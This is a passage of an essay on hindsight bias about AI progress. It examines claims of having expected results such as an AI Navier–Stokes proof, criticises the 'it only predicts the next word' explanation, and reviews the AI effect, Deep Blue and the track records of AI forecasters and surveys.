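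Steinhardt's and Todd's later comments can be compared with their own earlier forecasts. In 2021 Steinhardt doubted that models could score 50% by 2025. After they did so in 2022, he gave a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* (Steinhardt, 2022), whose abstract described progress as "much faster than predicted". After the Navier–Stokes proof, Todd called his 7% forecast "woefully off" and explained that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

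Neither man revised his account of what he had expected. But both were writing to score themselves and had their numbers in front of them, so these cases are little evidence of what people remember without notes. People who publish their misses are also unlikely to be typical. Schmidt could truthfully say that he had expected the breakthrough, but Marcus could not, given his July 2025 remark. Schmidt's correct prediction doesn't show that he is a good forecaster, because Todd picked it out after it had come true.

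OpenAI's model produced the Navier–Stokes proof when the company tried it on all six unsolved Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any", said Noam Brown, a researcher there (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). Like DeepMind after AlphaGo's first win, OpenAI had an interest in making its success look astonishing. It also had some reason to hope for success. OpenAI says it began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved and after a large improvement in its model (quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

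Those rumours were partly based on real events. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using AI on closely related problems for almost a year and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster later complained that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, and acknowledged the pair's priority on a related set of equations. A mathematician who had heard the rumours could honestly say on 8 September that the news was expected, but this would describe their expectations over the previous fortnight and would not show what they had thought in 2025.

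Many published reactions don't show whether people expected the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reported that some mathematicians were excited and others feared that AI would weaken human effort and understanding. Mathematicians in either group could have expected the proof or been surprised by it.

Mathematicians' experience of AI was also changing month by month. According to Epoch AI, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April 2026, and 25% did in August. Someone who began using these systems that summer may have expected the September proof based on a few weeks' experience. To check a claim of having expected the proof "in 2026", one would need to know the month.

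## How "it only predicts the next word" makes results look expected

People who find an AI result unremarkable often justify this by describing the simple mechanism behind it. They say that a language model only predicts the next word, or call it "autocomplete", a "stochastic parrot" or "pattern matching". These deflationary descriptions contain a good deal of truth, but even a true description of how a system works may not help us judge whether anyone should have expected what it did.

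### What the phrase leaves out

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). In training, the model receives a stretch of text such as "The cat is on the" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After billions of steps, the model can continue almost any text. To write, it picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

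What a model has to learn to predict the next word depends on the text. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and that finishing a syllogism about Socrates is a logic problem. A model could get these right by memorizing the sentences or by learning to add and to reason, and the training program counts the same token as correct either way.

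Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers, and developers train a second model to imitate the rankings and use its scores to adjust the first. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these stages change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged predictor. Developers also train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explains that these models still produce one token at a time.

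The word "predicts" describes a trained model only loosely. At first, the model's probabilities estimate how a document would continue. After further training, they also reflect which answers scored well, and those answers may be unlike anything in the original documents.

Many companies also connect their models to search engines, databases and other tools. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases. The model still chose one token after another, but GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

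### Why the phrase works so well afterwards

"It only predicts the next word" is short and familiar, and the sense-making experiments suggest that an explanation that comes easily to mind makes a result seem more foreseeable.

The phrase also fits any result. It was equally true of PaLM, which did badly on the MATH benchmark, and of Minerva, the further-trained version that did far better. If AI systems had failed at the 2025 olympiad, people could have explained the failure in the same words. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such explanations to saying that human behaviour is matter in motion, and write that statements like these "retrospectively explain everything while predicting nothing".

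This complaint has some mathematical support. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently. Knowing that a system predicts tokens therefore rules out very little about what it could do in principle. That knowledge also doesn't show that the system will succeed, because training may never find the right parameters.

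The word "only" makes the result sound unremarkable. Without it, the same fact can make the result more surprising. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, quoted in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about these models, but finds it noteworthy that it is "sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of how the training objective shapes models' errors, makes a similar point about rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. Once we recognise that the models are statistical next-word predictors, it is remarkable that they can use the cipher at all.

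Someone who says a model "only" predicts the next word seems to assume that a simple mechanism can't do anything remarkable. Anyone who really believed this in 2022 should have expected the models to fail at the olympiad, and should have been more surprised by the medal than most people.

An experiment could test whether the phrase increases hindsight bias. Researchers could tell two groups about the olympiad medal, explain to only one that the system works by predicting the next word, and ask both what an uninformed person would have expected. In the experiment on the fictional battle, an irrelevant detail produced no bias, so the phrase should raise people's estimates only if they think it helps explain why the system succeeded.

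### A test for explanations

A result supports an explanation only if, before the result was known, the explanation made it more likely than rival explanations did. Under this ordinary rule for weighing evidence, the strength of the support for one explanation over another is the probability the first gave the result divided by the probability the second gave it.

One account of language models is that they match each question to similar text they have seen. Another is that they learn general methods for solving problems. Suppose that in 2022 the chance of olympiad gold by 2025 was 5% if the first account was right and 40% if the second was. The medal was then eight times as likely under the second account, so anyone who had thought the two equally plausible should now be 89% confident in the second. The medal does not support "it predicts the next word", because that is true under both accounts.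 Someone who knew only that, and thought the two accounts equally plausible, should have put the chance of a medal at 22.5%.

The accounts also differ on which questions a model should get right.

| Account of the model | Familiar question | Familiar question with a crucial detail changed | New problem with no published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks up stored answers | Right | Gives the old answer | Wrong |
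| It matches surface patterns | Right | Often gives the old answer | Usually wrong |
| It has learned general methods | Right | Usually right | Sometimes right |
| It predicts the next word | Could be either | Could be either | Could be either |

A deflationary account can pass this test if it is specific enough to help show where models will go wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* used the task that models are trained on to identify particular weaknesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do much better, but that their accuracy still depends on how probable the output is as a piece of text. Anyone who thought that models simply applied general methods would have had no reason to expect this dependence.

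### What the slogans predicted

"Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. According to Lin, the phrase originally stood for a broad critique of the size of language models, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part. In a passage that Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues quote, Bender, Gebru and colleagues denied that a language model's text rests on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or an idea of what the reader is thinking.

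That is a claim about meaning, and it doesn't imply that a model will fail any particular exam. The olympiad medal therefore doesn't refute it, and nobody could have used it to predict the medal. The part about a model of the world is easier to check. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research in which models trained only on text represented colour words in a way that lined up with how people perceive colours. This counts against a strict reading of the claim, though it doesn't show that the models intend to communicate anything.

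People who called language models "autocomplete" rarely made a forecast. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a Second Thoughts blog post from when GPT-4 was new, comes closest with a related argument. It argued that language models had so far succeeded at tasks that need no background information or long revision, and warned readers not to assume that they would soon manage "large-scale open-ended creative work". The Navier–Stokes proof, which took thousands of copies of a model days to produce, looks like work of that kind. But the post's doubts were about making the language models of the time bigger, and developers have since changed how they train them. Davis's assurance in 2019 that the Winograd challenge was safe was much more clearly wrong.

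"Pattern matching" does make predictions, at least when it means matching surface features. One came true when researchers gave models altered versions of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues report that models kept giving this answer even in versions where the mother died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly male.

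Surface matching worked poorly on new problems. The olympiad sets new ones every year, and nobody had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for a model to copy.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defends a more careful version. He treats a model as a rule that turns each context into probabilities for the next token, and argues that its apparent reasoning reflects statistical regularities, with no guarantee of logical consistency. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came ten months later, doesn't contradict him, because a model without that guarantee can still produce a proof that passes a separate check. But his account would have fitted a failure equally well. A program that applied the laws of logic perfectly to inputs of limited length would also turn contexts into probabilities, so describing a model this way doesn't rule out reasoning. Calling it pattern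 matching doesn't rule out reasoning either, if the patterns include those of valid argument.

### What the mechanism does tell us

Deflationists are right that performance alone can mislead. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose makers had stored a sensible reply to anything a judge might ask. It would talk like an intelligent adult, but it would only be looking up answers, and most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner treat Blockhead as the hypothesis that evidence about language models has to refute. Neural networks can memorise on a large scale. In one study they learned the labels of huge numbers of examples, even though researchers had assigned the labels at random and there was no rule to discover.

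A high score therefore means little if the test questions were in the training data, and companies seldom let outsiders check that data. Writing new questions helps, but Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues note that nobody knows how different a question must be to count as new. Changing the names in a well-known puzzle may not be enough.

Knowing the mechanism also limits what we can conclude from a model's statements about itself. A model trained on people's descriptions of pain may write that it is in pain, and its training is enough to explain the sentence. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reject most deflationary arguments but find this kind plausible. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly criticizes how researchers use the word "reasoning". They apply it to the text a model writes before its answer, which makes that text sound like evidence of thought, and they can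 fall back on the technical meaning when someone objects.

Models also make mistakes that people don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that could name a celebrity's parent but, given the parent, could not name the celebrity. They could do so easily when the prompt contained both facts, so the problem was how training had stored the information. Other models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to use it.

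These are good reasons to doubt that a model understands what it writes, but they aren't reasons to have expected its successes. A critic can believe that a model understands nothing and still be astonished by what it proves, without contradiction.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a system can't have some mental ability because its operations can be described in simpler terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is just hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is just firing neurons. The argument works only with evidence that a system of that kind is incapable of the ability, and they think such evidence must come partly from experiments on how trained models behave and what happens inside them.

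People commit the fallacy when they argue that a model can't do something. People who call a success unremarkable argue the opposite, but their argument has the same gap unless they have evidence that a system of that kind was likely to succeed.

Grzankowski and colleagues say that a mechanical explanation should replace a mental one only if the two conflict and the mechanical one is better. They argue that deflationists seldom meet either condition. We can explain a person's action by her beliefs or by her neurons without having to choose, and the same may hold for a model. The mechanical explanation is simpler but less informative. Suppose a model correctly predicts where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out of the room. If it succeeded because it can track what people believe, it should pass other tests of that ability, and experimenters can check whether it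 does.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber object to the word "just" in "just next-token prediction". They argue that language models are like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers redesigned it for play. Developers have likewise gone on to train language models to answer questions and give advice. WD-40, by contrast, was designed to displace water, and people also use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have redesigned it for that. Grzankowski and colleagues also imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first model answers questions about pitchers well and questions about eggs badly.

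None of these replies proves that language models understand anything, and people who believe they do can also explain too much. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues attribute to the model receiving the word in chunks, called tokens, instead of letters. They compare other errors to the lapses people make when asked how many animals Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it should be Noah. The token explanation can be tested, because a model should do better when the letters are typed separately. But someone who counted every success as reasoning and excused every failure as a lapse would have an explanation that fitted any result, just like "it predicts the next word".

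### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Alan Turing had noticed something like it by 1948. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his remark that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. According to *CV*, a page on his website, he said in about 1970 that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", though people usually misquote this as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and must therefore find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do. Daring Fireball (2016) quotes the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, who described how each success,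 such as playing good checkers, brought a "chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'".

An experiment by the psychologists Monin and Santoro fits Tesler's explanation. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 traits were to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. The experiment shows a change in what people value, but it doesn't show that they forgot their earlier views.

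Chess is the standard example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought", Hofstadter told a reporter. "Now, I realize it doesn't" (*Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, The Spokesman-Review).

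Others in the same article disagreed. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, said Deep Blue was thinking. The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial and compared the machine to a pocket calculator. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go.

Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told his students such a win was many years away. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it could only play chess. But he rejected the popular argument that it was unintelligent because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, so the workings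 of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind.

Hofstadter's remark shows that the AI effect can occur without hindsight bias. He changed his mind about what chess requires but remembered what he used to think. He would have shown hindsight bias if he had come to believe that he had always considered chess a matter of calculation. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis recalled finding Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched even in 1979, but only "if memory serves and I am not deceived by 20/20 hindsight".

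### When changing the test is learning

Hofstadter may have been right to change his mind. *The AI Progress Paradox* defends such changes, arguing that we sometimes learn what a task requires only by building a machine that does it. Before chess computers, the only known chess players were humans, who have general intelligence, so it was natural to assume that chess required it. According to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell warns against the related mistake of treating success in one narrow field as a step towards general intelligence.

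This defence depends on evidence of how the machine did the task. There was plenty for Deep Blue, because its programmers had written the search. Davis noted that the program could find superb moves but couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" The blog makes the same argument about GPT-4, which did very well on a school biology exam that almost everyone would have thought, five years earlier, required substantial reasoning. It concludes that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge must be enough to do well on the exam. But no programmer wrote GPT-4's method. Without separate evidence that its reasoning was shallow, the argument is circular: the machine passed and isn't intelligent, so the exam can't require intelligence.

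Moving the goalposts means replacing a test of AI ability with a harder one after the first is passed, without admitting that the first was passed. Hofstadter wasn't moving the goalposts, because he admitted that his test had been passed and said what he had believed before. He also said that music or literature of real artistic quality would impress him next. Searle wasn't moving the goalposts either, if he had never accepted chess as a test. He held that human intelligence requires consciousness, and no chess result could show consciousness. A critic would be moving the goalposts if they had said in 2020 that language models would never solve unfamiliar mathematics problems, and now said that such problems were always a matter of pattern matching.

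A new test is easier to defend when the critic can point to a specific fault in the old one, such as leaked questions, and would have accepted the same fault as an excuse if the machine had failed. It also helps to choose the new test before anyone knows the result. The old test may still be a good measure of a particular task. A match against Kasparov, for example, remains an excellent test of chess. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tests of this kind from tests of general ability.

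Deep Blue showed that chess was weaker evidence of general intelligence than Hofstadter had thought, and that machines without general intelligence could do more than he had thought. A person who learns only the first lesson can dismiss each success and keep underestimating the next machine. *The AI Progress Paradox* drew both lessons. It expected human-level AI to take decades, but told readers to "always be prepared for particular tasks to be solved unexpectedly quickly".

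## When the claim to have expected an advance is true

Some people who say they expected an advance did expect it. In *On being wrong about AI*, published in late 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked his readers whether in 2010 they had foreseen the boom in generative AI. Ernest Davis, a critic of GPT-3, replied that he hadn't foreseen it in 2010, 2016 or 2019. Another reader wrote that he had seen it coming by about 2012 and tried to work on it, but lacked the funding. A third recalled that in the 1990s human-level AI had seemed possible at any time, but he didn't think it was imminent until 2016, after AlphaGo.

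Davis's answer is the opposite of what hindsight bias produces. The other two answers might reflect the bias, but they might also be true.

### Other reasons for saying "I expected this"

The speaker may have made the forecast. A record written before the advance can show this if it names the advance and roughly when it would happen. It helps to see the person's other forecasts, because someone who has made fifty can usually find one that came true. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post written after ChatGPT's release, said that people worried about AI had failed to foresee companies connecting early general-purpose systems to the internet. One reader replied that this had always been among their default scenarios, and cited work from 2015 and 2018 on the financial incentives to deploy ever more capable systems. The reader also had "a distinct memory" of making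 the point in online comments, but couldn't remember on which site. The publications are good evidence, although the reader admitted that they lacked some details of what happened, but the comments can't count as evidence unless someone finds them.

The people who now say "obviously" may also not be the ones who were surprised. Experts disagree so widely about AI that almost any outcome will match what some of them expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the top quarter of experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and the bottom quarter predicted less than 10%. Whichever group turns out to be closer, its members can truthfully say they expected the outcome.

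Researchers have to question the same people before and after an advance to separate true claims of having expected it from hindsight bias. If 25% of a group called the advance likely beforehand and 60% of the same group later say they did, at least 35% of the group must be wrong about what they said. If 25% say so afterwards, the totals show no bias, but some people may still have misremembered in opposite directions, so that their errors cancelled out.

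Other speakers thought an advance was possible, but not yet, as Lee Sedol did before his match with AlphaGo. In a more extreme case, Aaronson said in a 2009 podcast that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that it might plausibly take thousands of years. An interviewer can find out whether someone expected an advance around when it came, or only thought it possible eventually, by asking what year they had in mind and how likely they thought it was, then checking the answers against the record.

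Finally, someone may be stating what is reasonable to believe now. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he restated that view, said it had probably been true at the time, and explained why he now thought the models were close. A survey can test for this by asking separately what people believed before and what they believe today. People who have only changed their minds will give two different answers, and their answer about the past will match the record of what they believed then.

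### Forecasts that came close

Scaling laws gave some people a good reason to expect better language models. These laws describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers add parameters, training text and computing power. The error is approximately proportional to C^(−α), where C is computing power and α is a constant fitted to earlier models. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and a forecaster can extend the line to models that nobody has built. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29%.

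In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published curves showing that language models' prediction error fell as the models were scaled up. Anyone who trusted the curves could have expected GPT-3 to predict text better than GPT-2. But the curves didn't show which abilities would come with the lower error, so expecting GPT-3 to write working code required a further guess. Extending a curve for a particular task could also mislead, as it did for the MATH benchmark.

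Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes the success of some AI forecasters to "taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years, in August 2021. According to Nardo, Kokotajlo correctly described text predictors turning into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then into agents. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

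His forecasts about politics and culture did worse. He expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, with separate systems for religious communities, for example. Neither happened as he described. Kokotajlo reviewed his essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and Nardo quotes him saying he was "probably just wrong" about AI changing people's political views.

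He also expected some events later than they happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

Kokotajlo can fairly say that he expected chatbots to become agents. But his essay is famous because so much of it came true, so it is weak evidence of how many other people expected the same. Whether some of its predictions count as correct also depends on who grades them. For example, Nardo summarises one as "2026 is the age of the AI assistant", which is easier to mark correct after the event than a number is.

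A survey avoids some of these problems because it fixes the questions beforehand and keeps everyone's answers. Early in 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had followed the website's newsletter or posts. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far from typical of the public.

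| Benchmark | Best score given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning research | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
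| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI read the forecasters' few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecast. Some forecasters relied on the benchmark's reputation for difficulty instead of extending its trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report scores that made their models look dangerous.

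The survey's organisers had also given forecasters an outdated starting point. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey listed the Cybench record as 35% when a model had already scored 45%. If the median forecaster had added the same 27 points to 45%, the forecast would have been 72% instead of 62%, so the mistake can explain about half of the miss.

The same people did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. A participant could therefore have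 expected the year's progress on benchmarks and still have been surprised by the revenue.

### A scenario that ran too fast

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate programming early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened. They estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, something the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

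The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was predicted to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within categories before combining them. They thought this was a better measure than counting each prediction separately, which would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

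One of the measures shows how hard it can be to decide what someone predicted. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that horizons at 80% success had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their forecasting model that matched the scenario's speed. But the graph they published in April 2025 contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as its curve. The forecasting model is the better guide to their reasoning, but readers saw the graph, so a reader who says "AI 2027 was right about time horizons" is giving it credit for a different curve from the one it published.

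A pace below 100% doesn't prove that the authors expected faster progress than occurred. Todd notes that the scenario described the course of events they considered most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year for an event and still think it will probably happen later.

### Comparing groups of forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts from several groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and eighteen months.

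Many of his figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. *Introducing LEAP* adds that 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. The superforecasters qualified by their accuracy on mostly geopolitical questions, in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency or on Good Judgment Open. Every month the panel forecasts measurable outcomes. For many questions members give a low, a middle and a high estimate and explain their reasons in writing.

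Because the same people answer the panel's questions repeatedly, their answers can show who expected an advance and who changed their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point, and warns that the results of expert surveys still depend on how the organisers word the questions and whom they invite.

The table combines Todd's figures with the panel's own reports. Annualised revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year.

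| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro), 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
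| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | AI 2027 $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The programming result rests on few problems, though it looks like the worst miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model solved five, and the forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a test of that size.

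The time-horizon forecasts don't fit Todd's ranking of the groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected slightly faster progress by the end of the year than experts did. Superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. The institute's 2022 tournament supports the ranking better. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, experts had given a 25% probability to the score AI reached, and superforecasters had given it 7.2%. On QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, the figures were 43.5% and 20.1%.

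But whether superforecasters did badly depends on which questions one counts. The Forecasting Research Institute found experts and superforecasters almost equally accurate across all 38 tournament questions with known answers, including those on energy and weapons.

Verdicts on AI forecasting as a whole vary for the same reason. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT's release, judged that the experts had got the pace "just right" overall. A 2021 review of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, cited in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

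AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers some of the same years as Todd, and its results seem to contradict his because it grades differently. It marks the most prominent predictions right or wrong, while Todd looks at how late a prediction came true. A leader whose predictions all came true a year late would score zero on the Ledger and fairly well with Todd. By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

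Even a fixed question can be misreported. The institute first announced that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing cures for cancer. But it had asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. An expert could have answered 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. The institute corrected its wording after critics explained the problem.

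### Whether anyone should have known

Aaronson didn't claim to have expected the progress. He wrote his post after people online ridiculed his 2009 remark about thousands of years, and he agreed that he had been wrong. But he argued that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. Hardly any experts had predicted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in the podcast, had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but progress came from making neural networks bigger. Ray Kurzweil had predicted it, but with dates so precise that Aaronson doubted his method. Researchers still couldn't say in advance which abilities would appear at which size.

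One of his readers suggested, based on the history of chess, that perhaps people should have expected neural networks to improve as computers became faster. Chess programs that relied on search were weak in the 1960s and 1970s, and some researchers turned to programs that would plan and understand. But by the 1990s, with faster computers, much the same kind of search beat Kasparov. The reader admitted, however, that he had been an AI sceptic and drew this lesson "looking retrospectively". In 2009 many methods had failed to improve with faster computers, and the history of chess gave no particular reason to expect that neural networks would.

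Before GPT-3, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of AI researchers, made a more general argument. It held that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that progress over longer periods has been "impressively regular" in many fields, including computer hardware and some AI tasks. The 2022 tournament gives this some support, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended each trend. They also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.

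A trend also has to exist before anyone can extend it. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* argues that something like ChatGPT became foreseeable somewhere between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and that expecting anyone to have described it earlier would be asking a lot. That seems about right, so Aaronson's defence of his 2009 self mostly holds. He says he changed his mind sharply during the pandemic, once he saw the evidence.

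The best reply to Aaronson starts from the radical uncertainty he professed in 2009. He described it as being "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know whether human-level AI would take tens, hundreds or thousands of years. Suppose he had thought it equally likely to take 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. He should then have given it a one in three chance of arriving within a century, and about a one in ten chance within twenty years. Those odds would have justified taking the next few decades seriously, even without a principle that predicted neural networks.

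Aaronson reached nearly the same conclusion. He wrote that he had demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay the same. His ignorance was a good reason not to name a date, but he had treated it as a reason to expect nothing soon.

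## Self-driving cars and other failed predictions that now look foolish

People mock executives who promised driverless cars by 2020 for expecting them too early, just as critics mocked Aaronson for expecting AI too late. Once a deadline has passed, people can come to believe that the prediction could never have come true. Laboratory studies find a weaker hindsight effect for events that did not happen, perhaps because people give them little attention. That explanation would not apply to famous failures, which get plenty of attention.

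### What the companies promised

When the governor of California visited Google in September 2012 to sign a law on testing driverless cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that people would be able to ride in them within about five years (Mountain View Voice, 2012). He also expected them to be commercially available within a decade. He acknowledged that the cars still needed a human to take over in construction zones and had gone only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, which he called "not good enough".

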